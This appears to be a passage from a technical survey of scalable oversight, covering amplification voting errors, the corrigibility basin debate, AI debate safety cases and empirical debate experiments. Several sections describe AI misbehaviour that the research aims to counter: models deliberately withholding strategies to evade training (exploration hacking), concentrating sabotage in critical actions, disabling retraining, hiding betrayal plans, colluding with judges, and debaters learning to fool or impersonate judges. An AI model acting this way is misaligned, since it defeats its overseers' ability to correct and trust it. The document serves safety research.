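A majority vote among three independent copies reduces an error rate of 0.1 to 0.028. Taking a majority vote among three such groups, or nine copies in all, reduces it to 0.0023. But an error rate of 0.6 rises to 0.648 after the first vote and 0.72 after the second. Voting converges quickly to the correct answer only if the initial error rate is below 0.5, much as Newton's method converges quickly only from a suitable starting point.

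When amplification and voting alternate, the starting error has to be much smaller. Suppose each cycle multiplies the error by ten and then takes a vote among three copies. An error of 0.01 becomes 0.1 and then 0.028, and the next cycle raises it to 0.19. An error of 0.001 becomes 0.01 and then 0.0003. The break-even point is about 0.0034. Christiano argued that if voting reduces small errors more than proportionally, as squaring does, it will almost certainly outweigh amplification once the error is small enough, because amplification only multiplies the error. But he called squaring "basically the 'best case'" and thought that, in general, voting would more likely cut the error only by a constant factor, because well-meaning copies can't always agree or recognise a bad proposal. Voting also reduces capability, because the copies spend time arguing, so several amplification steps may be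 needed for each vote. He called a favourable balance "quite plausible but definitely not a sure thing".

The calculation depends on independent errors, which is a doubtful assumption for copies of one trained model. Suppose each copy has a total error rate of 0.1, all the copies make the same mistake 2% of the time, and their errors are otherwise independent. A vote among three copies then reduces the error only to 0.039, and nine copies voting in two stages reduce it to 0.021. No number of copies can bring the error below the floor of 0.02 set by the shared mistakes.

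Repeated voting can be harmful when the error rate depends on the question. Suppose each copy is wrong 60% of the time on the hardest 15% of questions and 1.2% of the time on the rest, for an average error rate of 10%. One round of voting lowers the average to 9.8%, but a second raises it to 10.7%. With more rounds it approaches 15%, because the majority becomes reliably wrong on every hard question.

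Errors are harder to correct in open-ended decisions than in ordinary error correction because many different answers may be acceptable. Christiano imagined an agent that picks at random from 99 good answers and one bad one. If copies with good answers can't recognise one another's answers as good, no voting scheme can bring the error below 1%. His proposal also assumes that the copies have similar ability. A malicious copy much smarter than the others could steer them towards failures too subtle for them to notice.

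### Does corrigibility correct its own errors?

Christiano had another reason to expect errors to shrink. In *Corrigibility* (Christiano, 2017), he calls an AI system "corrigible" if it helps people find and fix its mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in control. He claims that a sufficiently corrigible system will tend to become more corrigible, which makes corrigibility "a broad basin of attraction towards acceptable outcomes".

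An agent that has learned a distorted version of its overseer's preferences would normally build successors with the same distortion. Christiano argues that a corrigible agent would instead want its successors to share the overseer's actual preferences. Even if it knows those preferences only roughly, it knows that the overseer would want the approximation to improve. He compares a series of such agents to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine, where small missteps correct themselves, rather than along a balance beam.

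In terms of the error model, this is a claim that λ is below 1 for small departures from corrigibility. Christiano doesn't need X to answer every question correctly, as long as its mistakes leave it willing to accept correction. He calls the argument "not at all formal" and concedes that some small changes to a system would still push it out of the basin. He also says that learned corrigibility doesn't by itself protect against failures on unusual inputs.

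Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disputed much of this in exchanges with Christiano in 2018. He argued, among other things, that a small imitation error can matter a great deal, depending on its kind. If an imitation of a trustworthy person differs only in being slightly less intelligent, it is probably still trustworthy. If all anyone knows is that people can't tell it from the original, it could have any harmful property that people can't detect, and δ doesn't distinguish this case from the first.

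He also expected trained models to contain "weird squiggles", meaning odd failures on inputs that look ordinary. Powerful optimisation would tend to find those inputs, and a flawed model would then help to train the next one.

Christiano agreed that the plan couldn't rely on perfect imitation. He replied that if the system starts to produce strange inputs, developers can train on those inputs, and average performance should recover. He was more worried about rare, irreversible failures. He planned to have the stronger, amplified system inspect the weaker one's reasoning and search for inputs that would make it behave badly. He hoped a model could keep a wide margin between its behaviour and anything catastrophic, which should be easier than matching human preferences exactly. But he said if either reliable inspection or reliable behaviour proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that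 his approach was doomed.

Yudkowsky also objected to the idea of the basin itself. He thought deference was an unnatural shape for a mind, and compared it to a belief that 51 is prime. A system could perhaps hold that belief consistently, but almost everything else it learned would conflict with it, and more so as it became more intelligent. On this view the errors grow with capability, so λ would exceed 1 just when it mattered most. Christiano answered that he wasn't relying on corrigibility to carry over from familiar situations to new ones. He wanted to know how much larger a model must be to behave corrigibly on all inputs while doing its task equally well.

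They also disagreed about what happens when many agents combine. Yudkowsky imagined people who each work for one day, long enough to learn algebra, and who together carry out advanced mathematics that none of them understands. Their good intentions wouldn't shape the result, because none of them could see whether it was being put to good or bad use. Christiano accepted that combining trustworthy agents doesn't guarantee a trustworthy system. He aimed to combine them without introducing harmful optimisation, and suggested settling the disagreement with experiments on simple tasks.

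A commenter on the exchange suspected that the broad basin consists of systems that only seem corrigible. Such a system might spend 99% of its thinking on acting corrigibly and a well-hidden 1% on working out when it could safely stop. Christiano replied that a system waiting to betray its overseers isn't in the basin. The basin was supposed to ensure that betrayal would require a distinct event rather than a gradual decline, but developers would still have to prevent that event by other means.

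Even on Christiano's account, the basin protects only against gradual drift, and sudden failures require other methods. Neither he nor Yudkowsky had a measurement of how wide the basin is or whether ordinary training ends up inside it.

*“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (Byrnes, 2026) rejects iterated amplification but keeps part of the idea behind it, an agent that judges its plans by whether its supervisor would approve of them now. A useful system might need billions or trillions of such judgements, so a learned substitute has to make them, and it may drift away from the supervisor's views. It may also be unable to judge plans that the supervisor wouldn't understand. Byrnes doubts that amplification could produce systems powerful enough to matter for the risk from superintelligence. One reader thought such doubts might also rule out things language models have already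 done, since GPT-5.4 Pro, an OpenAI model, had solved an open mathematical problem. That result is evidence of what language models can do, but it didn't test amplification.

### Tests with people

Amplification works only if people can break hard tasks into pieces that someone with little context can handle. Ought (2018), a research organisation, studied this idea under the name "factored cognition" and built two web apps to test it with human participants. In Mosaic, people answered questions by recursively asking subquestions. Ought dropped that structure in Relay to see what strategies people would come up with.

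In its main published test, Ought (2020) asked whether people who each saw one step of an argument could together judge a claim about a film review. An expert read the whole review and wrote a claim that they were at least 90% sure was true or at least 90% sure was false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. At least four participants then judged each step without seeing the other steps. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

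The analysis covered 49 claims and 2,722 judgements. At depth 0 participants saw only the claim, at depth 1 they also saw quotations, and at depth 2 the argument had subclaims between the claim and the quotations.

| Depth | Accepted claims that were true | True claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 8% | 55% |
| 1 | 82% | 36% | 65% |
| 2 | 91% | 42% | 69% |

The improvement with depth is encouraging but fragile. Ought chose the passing marks afterwards, separately for each depth, to accept as many true claims as possible while accepting few false ones. With other settings, accuracy at depth 2 was only 55% or 59%. The results also don't establish that depth 2 is better than depth 1.

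Many of the mistakes came from missing context. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. Quotations from the review described the activists as "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats", which seemed to fit, but the reviewer meant immature adults. The evidence for that was too scattered across the review for the second expert to fit into a short quotation. Extra judges would have seen the same misleading extracts, so voting can't remove this kind of shared error. Ought looked more closely at nine false claims that the method had accepted under a different passing mark, and found that judges had overlooked missing evidence in eight.

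Ought hoped that depth-5 arguments would eventually be more reliable than depth-2 ones and would work for whole collections of books. This is demanding because an argument passes only if every step passes. Depth-2 arguments had 4.2 steps on average, and 42% of the true claims passed. If the steps were independent, each passed about 81% of the time. With the same branching, a depth-5 argument would have about 150 steps, and at 81% per step almost no true claims would pass. To match the 42% rate, each step would have to pass about 99.4% of the time.

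## From equilibrium to deployment: training, judge error and the mistakes that remain

Buhl and colleagues connect the debate theorems to a deployed model through a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Their example is a research assistant, an agent that works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours and replaces one to two weeks of human labour. It sends back something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the data centre. A second copy of the model advises researchers but can't run code, and it needs a separate, similar argument.

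The case for the agent makes four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At any approximate equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. During deployment, the error rate doesn't drift above a somewhat higher level, ε.
4. An agent with error rate ε can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The prover-estimator theorems are mainly relevant to claim 2, but all four claims have to be true. If the claims were independent and a developer gave each a 90% probability, the conclusion would have a probability of about 66%. Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong argument of this kind.

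### An equilibrium that training doesn't reach

To support claim 1, a developer needs a proof that debaters with realistic computing power can play at an equilibrium. Training must also have settled, so that small changes to either model no longer help. A developer can look for this by checking whether further training still raises the scores. The hardest part is showing that no large change would help.

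Players can fail to reach an equilibrium even when a game has only one. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move at random with equal probability. If both instead start with rock and always switch to the move that would have beaten their opponent's last one, they both play paper, then scissors, then rock, and so on forever.

Gradient training, which improves a model through many small adjustments, can even move players away from an equilibrium. Suppose one player chooses x to make the product xy small and the other chooses y to make it large. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0. If both players update simultaneously with a step size of 0.1, x becomes x − 0.1y and y becomes y + 0.1x. Their distance from the equilibrium grows by about 0.5% per step, so after 1,000 steps it is about 145 times its starting value.

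### How quickly players learn

In fictitious play, each player responds to the average of everything the opponent has done so far. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the players' average strategies approach an equilibrium in any zero-sum game with finitely many strategies, although convergence can be extremely slow.

Suppose two players use fictitious play in a game where each names a number from 1 to n, and the first player scores a point if the numbers match. Daskalakis and Pan showed in 2014 that the amount the players could gain by switching can shrink as slowly as t^(−1/n) after t rounds, if they break ties between equally good moves in the worst way. With n = 10, and ignoring constants, it takes 10 billion rounds to reduce the possible gain to 0.1. It would take 100 rounds at the rate of 1/√t, which Samuel Karlin conjectured for fictitious play in 1959. Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono proved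 in 2021 that Karlin's rate holds for this game if the players break ties in a fixed order. The tie-breaking rule can therefore change how fast play converges, though it doesn't affect the limit.

Other algorithms guarantee 1/√T after T rounds however ties fall. They limit a player's regret, which is how much more the player would have earned per round by using the best single strategy throughout. If both players have regret of at most r, neither can gain more than 2r by switching from their average strategies. For N strategies and payoffs between 0 and 1, a standard method achieves

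r = √(ln N / (2T)).

With ten strategies, reducing 2r to 0.1 takes about 460 rounds. Reducing it to 0.00018, the tolerance in the running example of prover-estimator debate, takes about 140 million rounds. In 2011, Daskalakis, Deckelbaum and Kim found a method that makes r shrink at a rate close to 1/T when both players use it.

Debate training doesn't meet the conditions of these results. The results concern the average of all the strategies a player has used, while a developer usually deploys the latest version of a model. The standard method also requires knowing what every strategy would have scored in each round, but a training debate shows only how one exchange turned out.

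Debaters also have far too many strategies to list. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are 50,000^1,000 possible statements of 1,000 words. The formula contains only the logarithm of N, so treating each statement as a strategy multiplies the number of rounds by about 4,700, which might be manageable. But the method keeps a separate weight for every strategy, and no computer could store that many. *Playing large games with oracles and AI debate* (Chen, Chen, Foster and Hazan, 2023) replaces the list with calls to an optimiser that can find good strategies. This keeps the computation feasible but assumes that the optimiser works, and a model that overlooks or avoids good arguments does not meet that assumption.

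Buhl and colleagues cite an efficient algorithm for games small enough to write out as a table, but they call this weak evidence because debate isn't such a game. They also acknowledge that debate may have "bad constants or exponents", which would make training impractically long, for example because a model struggles to turn patterns it has learned into step-by-step arguments. Pfau (2025), in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, points out that the proofs that gradient training converges efficiently cover convex problems, where every local minimum is also a global one. Training today's models is usually not a convex problem.

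### How often training catches a lie

Even a player who could learn from every success must first have one. Suppose an argument has d levels with q subclaims at each split, and a single false leaf makes the conclusion false. If Bob can't tell where the flaw is and picks branches at random, he finds it once in q^d debates on average. With nine subclaims and seven levels, that is once in 4.8 million debates. A training run of 100,000 debates would have only about a 2% chance of containing a success, so it would almost certainly never reward Bob for catching the lie.

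Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the number of debates at about ρ^d for ρ-stable arguments. In the running example, where ρ is 1.8, that is 61 debates. With 20 levels, it is about 127,000, compared with 10^19 for q^d.

Much of this improvement comes from excluding fragile arguments, since in the running example even a Bob who picks at random reaches a false leaf about once in ρ^d debates. Noise can also raise the number of debates needed, because training has to detect differences about the size of the honest prover's guaranteed reward, 1/ρ^(d+1). If individual payoffs had a standard deviation of 0.1, then at 20 levels it would take about 500 million debates to reduce the standard error to that size.

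### Exploration hacking

So far we have assumed that the debaters try to win, but a model might deliberately avoid a strategy so that training never reinforces it. Redwood Research's *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes this problem. Reinforcement learning strengthens only the behaviour that a model tries. If a model would use a certain counterargument once in a billion debates, and training lasts for ten million, there is a 99% chance that the counterargument never appears. The scores would level off just as they would at an equilibrium, so we can't tell the two cases apart from a flat training curve.

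*Exploration Hacking* (2026) is the first empirical study of the problem. It trained models to underperform in specific ways, then tested whether further reinforcement learning removed the behaviour. It concluded that exploration hacking is "a possible failure mode" for sufficiently capable models.

Brown, Kirch and colleagues (2026) studied how the judge's strength affects learning in a simplified debate. They first trained a critic to accept false answers about health, then rewarded it for correct verdicts. When the critic accepted a health lie, the judge penalised it with probability c, which was lower for weaker judges. Accepting a lie therefore earned an average reward of 1 − c, while rejecting it always earned 1. Rejecting lies was the best strategy under every judge, but the critic learned it more slowly when the judge was weaker. Even under a perfect judge, the critic was still improving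 when training ended. The researchers had trained the critic to accept lies, so its behaviour wasn't evidence of scheming, but the experiment shows that a weak judge can delay learning the best strategy without changing which strategy is best.

Buhl and colleagues want "exploration guarantees", meaning evidence that a model isn't passing up much reward. One way to look for this evidence is to sample many answers from a trusted model and see how much reward the best of them would earn. Another is to freeze Alice and train Bob further against her. If her reward barely falls, that is some evidence that the original training hadn't missed a much better strategy for Bob. But these tests give only a lower bound on how much a player could gain. The theorem needs an upper bound, and the extra training might also miss a better strategy.

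One commenter on the safety case argued that this requirement contains most of the difficulty of alignment. For a worst-case guarantee, developers would have to get a model to reveal anything it knows that they could verify, including an arbitrary password that training would never find by chance. That comes close to making the model want to share its knowledge, which is much of the goal of alignment. The commenter also expected debaters to keep improving with more training, so developers wouldn't know when the debaters were close enough to the best strategy, but still thought debate could be useful at some levels of capability.

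Buhl and colleagues describe the lack of exploration guarantees as a major gap and don't claim to have a solution. They are optimistic because the problem is relatively well defined. A developer only needs to show that a model isn't forgoing reward, and doesn't need to define or detect scheming. Buhl, commenting online as Marie_DB, applied this to collusion. A debater that deliberately ignores a flaw would have earned more reward by pointing it out, so evidence that debaters aren't forgoing reward is also evidence against collusion. She added that nobody yet knows whether any of the proposed methods will work.

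The accuracy theorem for prover-estimator debate can still apply when a model withholds arguments, as long as they matter on few enough questions. Suppose that on one question in 10,000 Bob withholds an argument worth a full point. This lowers his average payoff by 0.0001, which is within the tolerance of 0.00018 in the running example. But a model that can choose where to withhold arguments might choose the questions where a wrong answer does the most damage.

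### What perfect debaters would still get wrong

Claim 2 compares debate with an expensive ideal process, which Buhl and colleagues call M. In M, someone writes out every possible argument and counterargument, and a simulated human judges every path. Nobody can afford to run M, so debate tries to reach the same answers by following one path. If debate differs from M on a fraction a of questions, and M is wrong on a fraction m, then the total error rate is at most

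a + m.

Better training can reduce a, but it can't bring the error bound below m. If M is wrong on 3% of questions, cutting a from 5% to 0.5% lowers the bound from 8% to 3.5%, and even perfect training leaves it at 3%.

M can be wrong because of its structure. Suppose an argument that a model is safe uses "safe" to mean "passed its tests" in one branch and "won't cause harm" in another. Each small claim may look correct to the person judging it even though the whole argument is invalid. Cross-examination can expose the inconsistency, but prover-estimator debate has no such check. Some truths may also have no step-by-step argument that a person could follow.

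M also depends on human judgement. Random mistakes do limited harm because they average out. If a judge picks the wrong side at random in 20% of debates, the honest side's expected advantage falls to 60% of what it would be with a perfect judge. Training still rewards honesty, but it needs nearly three times as many debates for the same relative precision. Systematic mistakes don't average out, however many people judge. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, warn that evaluators' biases can lead to systematic mistakes when people assess models more capable than themselves.

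Training can also make a judge's weaknesses matter more. Brown-Cohen and Kenton (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, report that models trained against a language-model judge learn to fool it, and that adding an opponent reduces this. Training for too long against a flawed judge can make the answers worse, as in semi-convergence.

In most training debates, the judge is a model that simulates a person, and it could misrepresent human views or collude with the debaters. The simulator needs only human-level ability, so Buhl and colleagues hope to show that it isn't capable of either. They expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case.

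### Letting Bob rewrite the judge's answers

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes a way to tolerate systematic errors without finding them. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but nobody knows which. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute her. Before they start, Bob chooses up to a fraction ε of the questions. Whenever one of those comes up in the debate, he can replace the human answer with any answer he likes. If both players have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that would survive errors on any such set of questions.

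In the running example, overturning Alice's argument requires changing about 1.6% of its 4.8 million leaves. If Bob may change 0.1% of the leaves, he can change fewer than 5,000, so Alice wins. But suppose Bob may instead change 0.1% of all the questions people normally answer, and Alice's leaves make up less than 0.1% of those questions. Bob can then change all of her leaves, and Alice loses even though she is right.

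The choice of questions also matters when Alice is wrong. Trained debaters may steer towards strange questions that people rarely consider, and people could be wrong about most of these even if they are right 99.9% of the time in ordinary life. A developer could instead count errors among the questions that debates produce, which are easy to record, but would then have to justify assuming that people answer those questions well.

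Bob's set may be too large to write down, so Irving suggests storing it in a saved copy of Bob called Cliff. The judge can ask Cliff whether he rejects a particular question and rewind him after each answer. The judge also asks Cliff about random questions to check that he doesn't reject too many. But Cliff would need to have thought through a great deal in advance, and Irving is unsure what happens when the debaters have limited computing power.

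A reader asked how to measure ε when many questions have no known answers. One suggestion was to compare ordinary judgements with those of expert teams that take more time. Another was to raise ε until the method stops being useful and then lower it slightly. That would make the system as tolerant of human error as practical, but it wouldn't establish that human error stays below ε.

### Training that continues during deployment

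A model that plays well in training may behave differently in deployment, either because the tasks have changed or because it was only pretending to cooperate. Claim 3 relies on online training, the continued debates and retraining described earlier, to keep the agent's incentives the same. The developer retrains the agent after every k decisions.

If a single decision can cause at most D damage, an agent that suddenly turns on its developers can cause up to Dk damage in the k decisions it makes before the next update. Buhl and colleagues, following Christiano, call a setting low-stakes if Dk is small compared with the total value at stake. Retraining twice as often halves Dk.

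With a perfect training objective, the total loss over T decisions, compared with an aligned system, is of order Dk√T. If debate also leaves a fraction ε′ of errors, the bound becomes

Dk√T + Dε′T,

up to a constant factor. Dividing by DT gives the loss per decision as a share of the worst possible loss. The following figures ignore the constant and use k = 100 and ε′ = 0.01:

| Decisions (T) | Loss from learning | Loss from remaining errors |
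|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1 million | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 100 million | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 billion | 0.001 | 0.01 |

For the first 10,000 decisions, the bound is no better than assuming that every decision is as harmful as possible. The loss from learning falls to the level of the remaining errors only after 100 million decisions. More training barely improves the bound after that, because the bound cannot fall below the level of those errors. With k = 10, both numbers of decisions would be 100 times smaller.

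As in iterated amplification, a bound on total loss offers little protection when one decision could cause a catastrophe, because D would then be enormous. The bound also assumes that the developer keeps retraining the agent. If the agent can disable its retraining, k has no upper limit.

### A hundred mistakes in the wrong places

An error rate of 1% over 10,000 actions allows 100 mistakes. Suppose 50 of the actions are critical, and sabotaging the research requires getting at least ten of those wrong. If mistakes fall at random, the expected number of critical mistakes is 0.5, and the chance of ten or more is about 1 in 14 billion. An agent that chooses which actions to get wrong can make ten critical mistakes and still have 90 of its 100 allowed mistakes left.

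Buhl and colleagues therefore assume that every remaining error does as much harm as possible. They write Z for the smallest number of bad actions that could cause an unacceptable outcome, and argue that the agent can't take that many in one session. The expected number of bad actions in a session of n actions is εn, but keeping this below Z isn't enough, because an agent could save its mistakes for one session. An average error rate of 1% over 100 sessions is compatible with 99 perfect sessions and one in which every action is bad. The average alone guarantees only that

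the chance of Z or more bad actions in a session ≤ εn/Z.

With n = 10,000, ε = 0.01 and Z = 1,000, this chance could be as high as 10%. Reducing it to 0.1% would require an error rate of 0.01%. A developer could get a much better bound with evidence that errors are spread evenly across sessions, in addition to the average error rate.

To make Z large, Buhl and colleagues add a final check in which a version of the model debates whether the finished paper contains false claims. The developers run several of these debates and use the paper only if it passes all of them. If each debate had an independent 5% chance of passing a paper with false claims, three debates would all pass it one time in 8,000. As with voting in iterated amplification, shared blind spots would make the extra debates much less useful.

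Three of the safety case's four authors have since argued that shared blind spots are likely. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), they expect optimisation to concentrate mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them, even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage anything. Models that share weights and training data may also make the same mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues add that existing protocols, including debate, may not work because they have no good way to combine correlated evidence. A safety assessment could then look well supported because many pieces of research agree, even though they all contain the same error.

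The numbers also depend on developers running the system as described. The agent might interfere with its own retraining or persuade people to relax the restrictions, and Buhl called claim 4 the weakest part of the case for such reasons. Online training could also lower Z if the agent learned to do more damage with fewer actions. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise AI safety cases in general for concentrating on the moment of deployment. They point out that aviation engineers justify an aircraft's safety by decisions made throughout its development, and that a lack of crashes in testing is only part of the evidence. Buhl and colleagues make training central to their argument, but claims 3 and 4 would still need fresh evidence for as long as the agent is in use.

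Some harmful behaviour wouldn't count as an error. Many research questions have several good answers, and a model could consistently choose the ones that serve a hidden purpose. For example, Pfau describes a model that gives reasonable advice every time but steers researchers so that one direction stays hidden from them. He suggests training models so that a limited set of tests can't distinguish their choices among good answers from random ones. No one has yet worked out how to do this for language and code.

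For high-stakes uses, where a few bad actions are enough to cause serious harm, Buhl and colleagues suggest assessing candidate actions before the agent takes any of them. Suppose each candidate is unsafe 1% of the time, and a check can pick out a safe one if it exists. With three independent candidates, all three would be unsafe in only one decision in a million. But an agent could deliberately make all three unsafe for a particular decision, and its average error rate would hardly change.

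## What experiments show at finite capability

If the debate theorems are a good guide to real systems, a judge should get more accurate as the debaters get stronger, and should stay accurate when they are far more capable than the judge. Researchers can check this only on questions whose answers they already know. In the standard design, called sandwiching, a non-expert supervises an AI system on questions that experts can answer, and the researchers measure how close the non-expert comes to the experts. Good test questions are hard to find, so many experiments use reading comprehension instead. In the usual version, described in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the debaters can read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words, while the judge sees only the passages they quote.

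Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, where an adviser argues for an answer without an opponent. In the older experiments, the adviser has to defend the wrong answer half the time.

### The first experiments

In 2018 Irving and colleagues tested debate on the same set of handwritten digits that the rewinding test later used. Two debaters took turns revealing single pixels to a classifier that saw nothing else of the image. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. Accuracy was higher in the longer debate, but two lengths are too few to show a trend.

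In 2022, Parrish and colleagues tested debate with people on reading comprehension. Neither one-turn nor two-turn debates made judges significantly more accurate. In 2023, Michael and colleagues hired about half of New York University's debate team. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy when these debaters argued, but not when GPT-4 did.

In 2024 Khan and colleagues compared 23 configurations of language-model debaters. Judges became more accurate as debaters got better at winning, but in consultancy they became less accurate as consultants got more persuasive. This contrast was probably exaggerated, since *Empirical Progress on Debate* reports that the AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time.

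All of these reading experiments gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. Kenton and colleagues (2024) also tested debate on mathematics, coding and logic tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters. On these tasks, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy and didn't consistently beat a judge who answered alone. Some of the earlier gains may therefore have come from debaters supplying evidence rather than exposing bad reasoning.

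### Training debaters to win

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael varied debater strength through training. Llama 3 8B, a small model, debated copies of itself about short stories, with two turns each. The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate after the debaters were trained. Training consultants to persuade the same judge brought no such improvement. However, the judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo, a more capable model than the debaters, and its only disadvantage was that it hadn't read the stories.

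In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used a judge that could see everything but was less capable than the model being trained. Alice solved a competition-style mathematics problem, Bob criticised her solution within a word limit, and the judge decided whether her answer was right. One model learned to play both Alice and Bob. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress, except in one comparison run that trained directly on them.

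| Source of the reward | Best accuracy on unseen problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's opinion and training on the truth. The absolute gain was only 2.1 points, based on four debate runs and three runs without a critic.

Bob made a larger difference after accuracy peaked. Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her answers contained comments that impersonated the judge or Bob. With Bob, her accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer. A developer who doesn't have the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so staying near the peak for longer may matter more than the 2.1-point difference.

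Accuracy levelled off after about 40% of training, below what training on correct answers achieved. To see whether play had settled, the researchers matched versions of Alice against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob. After the 40% mark, neither player was consistently improving and there was no clear cycling. Buhl and colleagues' safety case needs this kind of evidence for its claim about equilibrium. But the matched versions were only 5% of training apart, so the test can't rule out a very different strategy that would win much more often.

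The same experiment clearly showed a stronger debater making the judge worse. In early runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long arguments. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but also left Bob less room to explain subtle errors. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think debate training will probably produce debaters that fool the judge unless developers restrict them.

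Being able to classify answers correctly didn't make Bob persuasive, either. He learned to classify Alice's answers well when the researchers rewarded him for doing so, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The theorems avoid this difficulty by assuming that the judge is always right about the small question at the end.

Prover-estimator debate has been tested much less. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou used reinforcement learning to train language models to play it on long texts and questions with checkable answers. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions but still reported "incentive misalignment". This suggests that following the protocol may not be enough to bring players close to equilibrium. It doesn't contradict the accuracy theorem, which covers only players who are close to equilibrium.

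### Longer debates

Extra rounds of debate made almost no difference in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, although in theory they let a judge settle harder questions. A proposer answered a coding or logic problem, and a critic chose whether to agree. Where debate helped, 94% to 99% of verdicts were the same whether judges saw only these opening statements or the rebuttals as well.

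Kenton, Janzer and colleagues likewise found no benefit from letting Alice reply to Bob when they used their normal judge. They then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its response to under 50 words. With the weakened judge, the critique helped and the reply helped further. Training under the weakened judge with the reply came close to the accuracy that the normal judge achieved with a critique alone.

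That is some evidence that extra rounds can make up for a weaker judge, but the arguments were poor. Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution, and Alice accused him of misconduct in capital letters. None of these debates had more than a few turns, and none worked down through a tree of subclaims as the theoretical protocols do, so they reveal little about a debate with seven or 20 levels.

### When the judge is much weaker

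*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* covers five pairs of models on 976 coding problems and 120 logic puzzles. The gain in the table is the improvement in macro-F1 over consultancy. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers.

| Debater and judge | Problems the debater solves alone | Problems the judge solves alone | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 73.7% | 65.2% | 7.3 to 14.0 points |
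| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B (code) | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 points, not significant |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B (code) | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points, not significant |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 (logic) | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash (logic) | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 points |

The width of the gap doesn't predict the result. Two of the coding pairs have nearly equal gaps, but debate helped in only one of them. Debate also helped in the pair with by far the widest gap, although gaps on different tasks aren't directly comparable. The range for the first pair comes from two judge prompts, so the prompt's wording mattered about as much as debate did.

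Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's points for itself. These two conditions held or failed together in all five pairs, so the data can't separate their effects. In consultancy, the gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts that researchers reviewed. With a critic, that fell to between 16% and 31%, and the judge mostly summarised what the debaters had written. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), by the same team, adds a mathematics task and describes the pattern as a threshold in judge capability, above which debate helps.

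In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) kept the debaters fixed and varied the judge. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated 100 pairs of claims about little-known science and technology, taking three turns each. The researchers recruited human judges so that about half began with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

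Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who had a single adviser. The rise is statistically significant, but guessing alone could explain about half of it, because anyone who gave up a mistaken belief and guessed would be right half the time. The percentages correspond to groups of 92 and 80 people, which are too small to distinguish the nine-point difference in final accuracy from chance.

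Confident judgements were more often correct, though. In a larger pool that included people who later discussed the debate in groups, 61% of judgements made after reading the debate were correct. Among those with a stated confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75% were correct, but only 28% of judgements were that confident. A developer could train only on confident verdicts, but would have to discard most of the verdicts collected.

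Carro and colleagues also tested eight language models as judges without telling them what to believe. After the debate, two became more accurate and six less accurate. Only two of these changes were statistically significant. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is no better than guessing. The other two small models also became less accurate.

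Enlarging a panel of model judges from three to seven made no significant difference to accuracy, and discussion could spread mistakes. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in a correct minority abandoned their answer 16.5% of the time, while judges in a mistaken minority corrected theirs only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, correct minorities abandoned their answer 11.1% of the time and mistaken minorities corrected theirs 27.8% of the time. Copies of one model are also a poor basis for the voting that Christiano proposed for amplification, which requires judges who can recognise a good answer.

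### Scaling laws for oversight

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight changes across a whole range of models. They treated it as a contest between a Guard, which supervises, and a Houdini, which tries to get past it. Every model played both roles in four games:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify and vote out one hidden opponent. The villagers are Guards.
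- In Debate, a judge acts as the Guard and picks a winner after three rounds. The researchers used 20 questions from each of four data sets.
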